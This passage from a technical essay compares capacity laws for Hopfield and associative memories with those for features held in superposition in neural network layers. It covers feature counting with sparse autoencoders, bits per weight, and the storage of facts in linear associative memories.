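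These conditions are still not enough for an autoencoder with a ReLU and no sparsity penalty. If four features form two antipodal pairs at right angles, an autoencoder with the same four directions rebuilds every hidden vector exactly. So does one with all four directions rotated by 30°, because each antipodal pair copies the vector's coordinate along that pair's axis.

The same arrangement can give the wrong number of features. Suppose the true features are three directions 120° apart in a plane. An autoencoder with four latents in two antipodal pairs rebuilds every vector exactly. An autoencoder that uses the three true directions for both reading and rebuilding returns only half the vector when features 1 and 2 are equally active. Reconstruction error would therefore favour four features over the correct three. A sparsity penalty can help, because the true directions need only one latent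 to represent a single active feature, while the antipodal pairs often need two.

High scores on other tests don't prove that the list is right either. Shi and colleagues cite recent experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### An effective number of features

A different approach avoids deciding which latents are real features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each latent's share of the total activity, p_i, and define the effective number of features as

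F = exp( −Σ_i p_i ln p_i )

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. F is 4 if four latents have equal shares, but about 2.6 if one has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each. Rarely used latents add little, so F is less sensitive to the size of the autoencoder than a simple count. In tests with suitable regularisation, F levelled off as the researchers added latents. In toy models, F had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

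Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of "virtual neurons" that would carry the activity without interference. This is different from the number of distinct features. Suppose an autoencoder correctly recovered 10,000 features, and the i-th most common had a share of the activity proportional to 1/i. F would be about 740. In a layer of 1000 units, that is 0.74 features per unit, which they would classify as no superposition. Yet 10,000 readable directions in 1000 dimensions must overlap. F describes how evenly the network spreads its activity, so a capacity law for distinct features would need a different number.

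### Counting relative to a stated list

One reply is that the count doesn't require a uniquely correct list. Researchers could agree on a list of properties, a type of readout and an allowed error, then count how many of those properties the readout can recover from a layer. Many sciences count things relative to a chosen resolution, and even the capacity of a Hopfield network depends on how many wrong units the definition allows.

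Shi and colleagues propose such a measure, the packing degree. It is the largest number of features that one decoder of a given type can read within a given error, divided by the number of dimensions. Each counted feature must overlap with at least one other. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, suppose the decoder may leave at most 10% of each feature's variance unexplained. If each feature is present with probability 0.09, a ReLU decoder stays within that limit and the packing degree is 2. At a probability of 0.10, it narrowly exceeds the limit and the packing degree is 0. With a linear decoder, the packing degree is 0 at both probabilities.

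A feature count has to state an error and also specify how the features vary together, which Shi and colleagues likewise require for a fair comparison. Suppose a layer of two units holds two independent numbers, x and y. If someone adds x + y to the list of features, a linear readout can recover all three exactly, and the three can be assigned overlapping directions that produce the same activations. The packing degree is then 1.5. Adding x + 2y and other sums would raise it without limit, although the layer still holds only two independent numbers.

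With these conditions fixed, a relative count is useful for comparing layers. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, for example, had a known list of 10,000 words. Someone could count how many of those words are readable at 200 dimensions and at 800, using the same texts, type of readout and allowed error. The difference would show how much the extra width helped for that list. Each count would be a lower bound on the number of readable properties, because the layer may represent others that aren't on the list.

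A relative count cannot show that a layer is full or that it has exceeded a theoretical limit on all its features. It also does not show that the rest of the network uses the counted properties. Shi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: that a value is readable, that a direction is correctly identified, and that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the expected route.

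Feature counts may be more reliable for measuring growth than for measuring totals. If a dictionary splits every true feature into two at both 200 and 800 dimensions, both totals are double the true number, but their ratio is correct. If it splits features more often in the wider layer, the count grows even when the number of features does not. Researchers can check for this in toy models with known features, but in a language model they would need independent evidence that the amount of splitting stays the same across widths.

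## Which capacity laws carry over from patterns to features

Even with an agreed list of features, a layer's capacity depends on which resources are limited. A Hopfield network has a fixed number of weights, which all its patterns share, while the toy model gains a new set of weights with each feature. Most laws about memories apply when the number of weights is fixed, and most laws about superposition apply when it grows with the number of features, so they can give very different numbers for systems of the same width.

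### Sparse patterns

The limit of 0.138N applies to patterns in which half of the units have each value. A network can store many more patterns if only a small fraction a of its units is active in each one. Tsodyks and Feigelman showed in 1988 that for very small a, the limit approaches

P ≈ N / (2a ln(1/a))

The learning rule, in the form that Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, give it, is a Hebbian rule with the average activity subtracted. Active units have the value 1, silent units have the value 0, and the weights are

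J_ij = 1/(N a(1 − a)) Σ_μ (ξ_μi − a)(ξ_μj − a)

The law follows from this rule by a signal-to-noise argument. With the network in pattern 1, that pattern contributes 1 − a to a unit's input if the unit should be active and −a if it should be silent, a gap of 1. Crosstalk from the other patterns comes through the aN active units, so it is a sum of about P × aN random terms. Each term has variance 1/N², so the total variance is aP/N. This is the earlier P/N multiplied by a, because silent units contribute nothing.

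A unit fires if its input exceeds a threshold θ between 0 and 1. A silent unit fires by mistake if the crosstalk exceeds about θ, which has a probability of roughly exp(−θ²N/(2aP)). There are nearly N silent units and only aN active ones, so the false activity stays smaller than the pattern itself only if this probability is below a. Taking logarithms gives

P < θ²N / (2a ln(1/a))

The law of Tsodyks and Feigelman is the case where the threshold θ is 1. But the active units have an input of about 1 plus crosstalk, so a threshold of 1 would silence half of them. The threshold can approach 1 only as the crosstalk vanishes. At the capacity limit, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 1/√(2 ln(1/a)), which is 0.33 for a = 0.01 and still 0.19 for a = 0.000001.

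The formula therefore overestimates capacity at realistic levels of activity. For 1000 units and a = 0.01, it gives about 10,900 patterns. Feng and Brunel calculate the best threshold, which is about 0.61 at this activity and lowers the estimate to about 4,000. With 4,000 patterns, about one silent unit fires by mistake at the first update, and an average of 0.3 units out of the ten active ones fall silent. With 10,900 patterns and the same threshold, about 30 silent units would fire, three times the number of active units in the pattern.

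Measurements support the lower figure. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* reports that the constant in this law is typically 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 1/2 in the theory. For the same network, that would mean roughly 2,200 to 4,300 patterns.

### Bits per weight

A network can store more patterns as they become sparser, largely because each pattern contains less information. For dense patterns, Krotov and Hopfield argue that a network of N units has at most N² connections, each of which can store a few bits, and that describing one pattern takes about N bits. The number of unrelated patterns the network can store therefore grows at most in proportion to N, whatever the learning rule.

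A sparse pattern takes fewer bits to describe than a dense one. For 1000 units with 1% active, it takes about 81 bits instead of 1000, so the same weights could hold about 12 times as many patterns. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015) explains that lowering the activity increases the number of patterns while the total information stays roughly constant. When the number of active units grows only as the logarithm of the total number of units, N, the number of patterns can grow almost as N².

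Dividing the total information by N² gives the number of bits per weight. Feng and Brunel's formulas lead to the following values.

| Patterns | Hebbian weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, half of the units active | 0.14 bits | 2 bits |
| Sparse, in the limit of very small a | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

The sparse limit is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight. Sparsity helps the Hebbian rule store more information per weight, but it lowers the amount that the best possible weights can hold. The Hebbian rule approaches the limit very slowly as patterns become sparser. At a = 0.01, Feng and Brunel find its capacity is still only about a third of the best possible. The estimate of 4,000 patterns corresponds to 0.32 bits per weight. The network can store 29 times as many sparse patterns as dense ones, but they hold only about 2.3 times as much information in total.

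The weights do not need high precision. Feng and Brunel also reduce each Hebbian weight to one of two values, which lowers the capacity for sparse patterns by a factor of only 1.57.

Willshaw and colleagues described an even simpler memory in 1969, with weights that are either 0 or 1. It stores pairs of sparse patterns, a key and a value. All weights start at 0. Storing a pair sets the weight between every active key unit and every active value unit to 1, and these weights stay at 1. During recall, a value unit fires only if its weights from all the active key units are 1.

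Suppose the keys and values have 1000 units each, with ten active. Each pair sets 100 of the million weights to 1, and after about 6,900 pairs half of the weights are 1. The correct value units always fire. A wrong unit fires only if all ten of its relevant weights are 1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so about one wrong unit fires at each recall. Specifying which ten of the 1000 units are active takes about 78 bits, so the memory holds roughly 0.54 bits per weight. In much larger memories, with N units and about log₂ N of them active, the capacity approaches ln 2, or 0.69 bits per weight, by the same calculation.

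A network that completes its own patterns has a lower capacity because its weights are symmetric, so half of them are duplicates. The benchmarking study cites a theoretical limit of (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, from Palm (1980), and its own value for the Willshaw rule is 0.37.

### Exponential memories

Dense associative memories can store more patterns than the counting argument seems to allow, but Krotov and Hopfield explain that these capacities assume an unlimited number of memory neurons, since each pattern needs one of its own. Under that assumption, the number of patterns can grow as N^(q−1) if the energy uses the q-th power of each overlap, and exponentially if it uses an exponential function.

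Counting the weights removes the contradiction. In a memory with a cubic energy, 1000 units and 10,000 random patterns, the crosstalk is about 0.17 of the signal by the noise formula given earlier, so a stored pattern is almost perfectly stable. In an ordinary Hopfield network, the crosstalk would be three times the signal. But the cubic memory needs 10,000 memory neurons with 1000 weights each, so it uses 10 million weights to store 10 million bits. An exponential memory also stores one bit per weight, because each pattern of N bits needs its own N weights.

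If the input supplies the patterns, a network can process far more of them than its weights could store. *Exponential Capacity in an Autoencoder Neural Network with a Hidden Layer* (Alemi and Abbara, 2017) describes a network that receives a pattern of plus and minus ones, sends it through fixed random weights to a larger hidden layer, and uses learned weights to reproduce it. The number of patterns it can reproduce per hidden unit grows exponentially with the ratio of hidden units to input units.

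With 1000 inputs and 2000 hidden units, Alemi and Abbara's approximate formula gives about 200,000 patterns for 2 million learned weights. The hidden activity carries the whole pattern from input to output, so the weights don't have to store the patterns. Storing them would take 100 bits per weight, far more than a weight of ordinary precision can hold. The task becomes much harder if the network must also correct errors in the pattern. In a preliminary calculation that required the network to tolerate one wrong input, the capacity fell as the hidden layer grew.

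This autoencoder still counts patterns, but its capacity is a number of distinguishable activations, as in the feature laws.

### How many features a layer can distinguish

In m dimensions, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. For two random unit vectors, the probability that their overlap exceeds ε in either direction is at most about 2 exp(−mε²/2). With n directions there are about n²/2 pairs, so random choice can keep every overlap below ε for up to roughly

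n ≈ exp(mε²/4)

For 1000 dimensions, this is about 22,000 directions with overlaps below 0.2, or 6 billion with overlaps below 0.3.

We can't tell from this law alone how many features a network can read. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping each pair of directions apart does not guarantee that sums of them can be decoded. If ten active features each overlap with an absent one by 0.3, the absent feature could have a readout of 3.

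Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derive how many dimensions a single linear readout needs to avoid such failures. They require every readout to be within ε of the true strength for every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that, for n features, on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough and on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary.

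A width on the order of k² log n is enough. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can add at most k × ε/k = ε of crosstalk. Putting ε/k into the formula for random directions gives a width of 4k² ln(n)/ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because a network can read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. Only the overlap between each readout direction and the other features' representing directions matters. The proof has four steps:

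1. The table of all these overlaps is a matrix of rank at most m with entries close to 1 on its diagonal. If m is small compared with the number of features, such a matrix must also have a large entry off the diagonal.
2. The same is true for any sufficiently large subset of the features, so large overlaps occur throughout the table.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, turns this into a minimum number of large overlaps. Some readout must therefore overlap substantially with at least 2k features.
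4. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. If those k features are active together, their crosstalk adds up and the readout fails.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to readouts with a bias and a nonlinear function, so the k² requirement still applies to the toy model's ReLU readout if that readout must work on every input.

For ten active features and an error of one half, the guarantee for the random construction covers only about two features in 1000 dimensions. Guaranteeing 3.5 million features would take about 24,000 dimensions. The earlier estimate of 3.5 million features in 1000 dimensions used a weaker criterion, an average of one false reading per input when the active features are chosen at random. Capacity depends heavily on the criterion, as it does with exact and tolerant recall in memories.

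A sparse solver must also work on every input, but it needs only a width of order k log(n/k). Counting the possible inputs gives a similar width. There are about (n/k)^k ways to choose the active features, ignoring smaller factors, and the logarithm of that number is k log(n/k). Choosing ten features out of 3.5 million takes about 196 bits, or 0.2 bits for each of 1000 dimensions. If each dimension had just 16 distinguishable levels, the layer could carry 4,000 bits, so specifying which features are active takes up little of its capacity. A linear readout needs extra dimensions because it cannot use the input's sparsity to work out which combination is present.

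### Shared weights and separate weights

The following table compares systems with 1000 units or dimensions. Each pattern in the sparse memories has ten active units, and the feature layer has ten features active at once.

| System | Items | Weights | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network, dense patterns | 138 patterns | 499,500 | At most about 1.5% of units wrong |
| Hopfield network, sparse patterns, limiting formula | 10,900 patterns | 499,500 | Few false units, for very small a |
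| The same, with the best threshold | 4,000 patterns | 499,500 | About one wrong unit per pattern |
| Willshaw's memory | 6,900 pairs | 1 million, one bit each | About one wrong unit per recall |
| Dense associative memory, cubic energy | 10,000 patterns | 10 million | Stored patterns almost always stable |
| Feature layer | 3.5 million features | 3.5 billion | About one false reading per input |

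The feature layer holds over 300 times as many items as the sparse Hopfield network, even by the generous formula, but it has about 7,000 times as many weights. With only a million weights, a layer with 1000 dimensions would have room for just 1000 features, which could all be at right angles. A narrower layer can hold more. By the same criterion as in the table, the best choice is about 440 dimensions with 2,300 features, so most of the layer's apparent advantage disappears.

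The two systems also differ in how much information their weights must contain. A memory has to store whatever patterns it receives, so its weights must contain information about all of them. A feature code can assign any suitable direction to any feature. The directions could come from a random number generator, in which case the 3.5 billion weights would contain no more information than the generator's starting value. The law for sparse patterns therefore can't be used to estimate feature capacity, because it describes how much content a set of weights can store, while the law for features describes how many values one activation vector can keep distinguishable.

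Dense associative memories, like the feature layer, have separate weights for each item, but their capacity laws don't apply to the feature layer either. Those laws give the number of complete patterns that repeated updates can hold stable. They also depend on a steep function that lets one pattern dominate, whereas a feature layer has to output several features at once.

### Computing features with a fixed number of weights

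The comparison holds better when a network has to compute with its features, because each layer's fixed number of weights must then specify what the layer computes.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for several families of tasks including permutations and pairwise logical operations, computing n features in superposition requires at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons and n log n parameters. A network with m neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m features.

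The number of weights in a network limits how many features it can permute. In a permutation task, each of n input features must activate a different output feature, and the weights determine which one. There are n! possible permutations, so specifying one takes about n log₂ n bits. If each weight holds a limited number of bits, the network needs on the order of n log n weights. A network with a fixed number of layers of m neurons each has on the order of m² weights, so n can be at most of order m²/log m.

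For 1000 neurons, that is about 145,000 features, leaving out constant factors. Specifying one permutation of that many features takes about 2.3 million bits, or 2.3 bits for each of a million weights. Krotov and Hopfield make the same argument for patterns, but here the weights have to store a rule for connecting features.

Networks can nearly reach the limit on some tasks. Adler and Shavit construct networks that compute pairwise ANDs using on the order of √(n log n) neurons, while representing the features alone can take as few as log n. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a small network trained on the AND task, concludes from this gap that models probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

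The limit applies only to architectures that can perform every task in the family, given the right weights. It doesn't limit how many features a network can handle in one particular task with a regular structure. For example, a network that copies every feature unchanged doesn't have to store which feature goes where. The argument also assumes fixed depth and limited precision.

Within such a task, the achievable number of features depends on how cleanly each layer has to represent its results. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions. The one by Hänni and colleagues keeps every feature approximately readable by a linear map and supports circuits of width about m^(3/2). Adler and Shavit's reaches a nearly quadratic width by applying a threshold after each stage. For 10,000 neurons, again ignoring constant factors, the first supports one million features and the second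 about 11 million.

The logarithmic law holds again if every computed feature has its own readout unit. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates how wide a superposed vector must be for separate units to compute ANDs of pairs of features from it. When k is small compared with any power of n, the number of features, the necessary width is 2 to 16 times k ln n. The factor depends on the readout and on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or an error must only be unlikely. The calculation counts the width of the vector but not the weights of the readout units, so it doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's bound.

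### Storing facts in a matrix

A linear associative memory with d dimensions also has a fixed number of weights, d², however many key-value pairs it stores. A pair can store a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" if the key represents France and the value represents Paris.

The first section explained that such a memory can return freely chosen values exactly for at most d keys. It can store far more pairs if the values come from a known list and the correct one only has to score highest. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that for P pairs of independent random Gaussian vectors, the dividing line is

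d² = 2P ln P

In the limit of large d, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every pair correctly if d² is larger than this by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly no matrix does if d² is smaller by any fixed percentage.

A noise estimate gives the same formula. The correct value has a score of about 1, and each wrong value has a random score with standard deviation √P/d. The largest of P such scores is about √(2 ln P) times the standard deviation. Setting this largest score equal to 1 gives d² = 2P ln P.

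Counting constraints gives the same growth law. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) starts with a random matrix, which gives the correct value the highest score with probability 1/P. In a simplified problem where each key has its own separate list of wrong values, the chance of getting all P pairs right is (1/P)^P, or exp(−P ln P). The matrix has d² adjustable weights to compensate for this small probability, so the limit should occur when P ln P is proportional to d². The paper's full calculation also gives the constant 2.

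For 1000 dimensions, the formula gives about 46,500 pairs. The true number may be higher, because capacity approaches the formula's limit slowly as the dimension grows. In simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues, trained matrices stored more pairs than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the estimate to about 67,000.

Specifying which value belongs to which key takes about P log₂ P bits. At the capacity limit, this comes to 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72, bits per weight, which is exactly the limit for sparse patterns in a Hopfield network. The two agree because both limits come from calculating when a signal of 1 exceeds the largest of many Gaussian noise terms.

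The Hebbian matrix needs four times as many weights to retrieve every pair. Its limit is d² = 8P ln P, which gives about 13,200 pairs for 1000 dimensions. Most of this disadvantage comes from requiring every pair to be right. One proof by Barnfield and colleagues uses a Hebbian matrix for most of the dimensions and reserves a small share to repair the pairs it gets wrong. This reaches the best possible limit, so for large d the Hebbian matrix retrieves all but a small fraction of the pairs correctly even without the repair.

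The logarithm disappears if the correct value only has to rank near the top, which may be enough when later layers can choose among the candidates. Barnfield and colleagues calculate how many pairs can be stored if the correct value must beat the average of the strongest 1% or 10% of wrong values, for all but a vanishing share of the keys. For 1000 dimensions, their formula gives about 123,000 pairs for the top 1% and 246,000 for the top 10%. If the correct value only has to beat the average of all wrong values, the formula gives two pairs per weight, the same as Gardner's limit for dense patterns.

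Networks often split such a map into two smaller matrices joined by a narrower layer. Giorlandino and colleagues find that this reduces capacity only a little. With d/2 dimensions in the middle layer, the limit for P ln P falls from 0.50d² to 0.46d². With d/4 dimensions, it falls to 0.31d², although the two matrices together have only half as many weights as the full one. Giorlandino and colleagues prove that suitable matrices exist up to these limits, but nobody has proved, for the original problem, that matrices of these sizes can't exceed them.

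We can apply these laws to features if the keys and values are features and we want to know how many links between them one matrix can store. Barnfield and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of facts stored by language models grew in proportion to their parameters, as the laws predict apart from a logarithmic factor. But the laws leave out the numbers needed to store the vectors themselves. For 46,500 pairs in 1000 dimensions, the keys and values contain 93 million numbers, compared with a million in the matrix. Leaving them out is reasonable if the network already uses those vectors for other purposes.

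Real keys may also resemble one another, which the theory of random vectors doesn't account for. In Hebbian storage, this resemblance adds the crosstalk mentioned earlier, which extra random features cannot remove. If the values are random and each of 100 keys has a similarity of 0.1 to every other key, the formula in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* limits the cosine between the retrieved and true values to about 0.71. A better learning rule or different keys could raise this limit, but the capacity formula for independent vectors would still be the wrong one.

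### Whether sparsity plays the same role

In a sparse memory, most units are inactive, whereas in a sparse feature layer, most features are absent but the units can all be active. If ten features in random directions are active in 1000 dimensions, almost every unit has a nonzero value. Measuring the share of active units therefore gives a but little information about k.

In the sparse-pattern law, a is the share of units active in a pattern. Substituting the share of active features can give a plausible but misleading capacity. With 10 of 3.5 million features active and N = 1000, the law gives about 14 million patterns, close enough to the feature estimate to be mistaken for a confirmation. But with that value of a, each pattern would have an average of 0.003 active units, so nearly all the patterns would be empty.

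Sparsity also has a much stronger effect when each feature has its own weights. Halving k from ten to five in 1000 dimensions raises the number of features from 3.5 million to about 1.3 trillion, under the same criterion of one false reading per input. In the sparse-pattern law, halving a from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the number of patterns only from 10,900 to 18,900.

With shared weights, the roles become almost the same. If a Hebbian matrix in m dimensions links each of P features to another feature, and k input features are active at once, then each active feature adds crosstalk from all P stored links. The main part of the noise therefore has variance kP/m². This variance depends on both the number of stored items and the number of active ones, so it combines the two earlier noise laws. Requiring fewer false outputs than correct ones gives the first limit below. The second limit is the sparse-pattern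 law, rewritten with s = aN for the number of active units.

P ≈ m² / (2k ln(P/k))

P ≈ N² / (2s ln(N/s))

Each limit is the number of weights divided by the product of a logarithm and twice the number of active items. In 1000 dimensions with ten active features, the first limit is about 7,500 links and the second is about 10,900 patterns. Halving the number of active items raises both limits by a factor of about 1.7.

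Both are limiting formulas for random vectors, and including smaller noise terms would lower the first to about 6,000 links at this size. A better matrix might also store more links than the Hebbian one. Still, the first is the right kind of estimate for a layer that has to transform its features, while the 3.5 million figure applies only to a layer that has to keep them readable.
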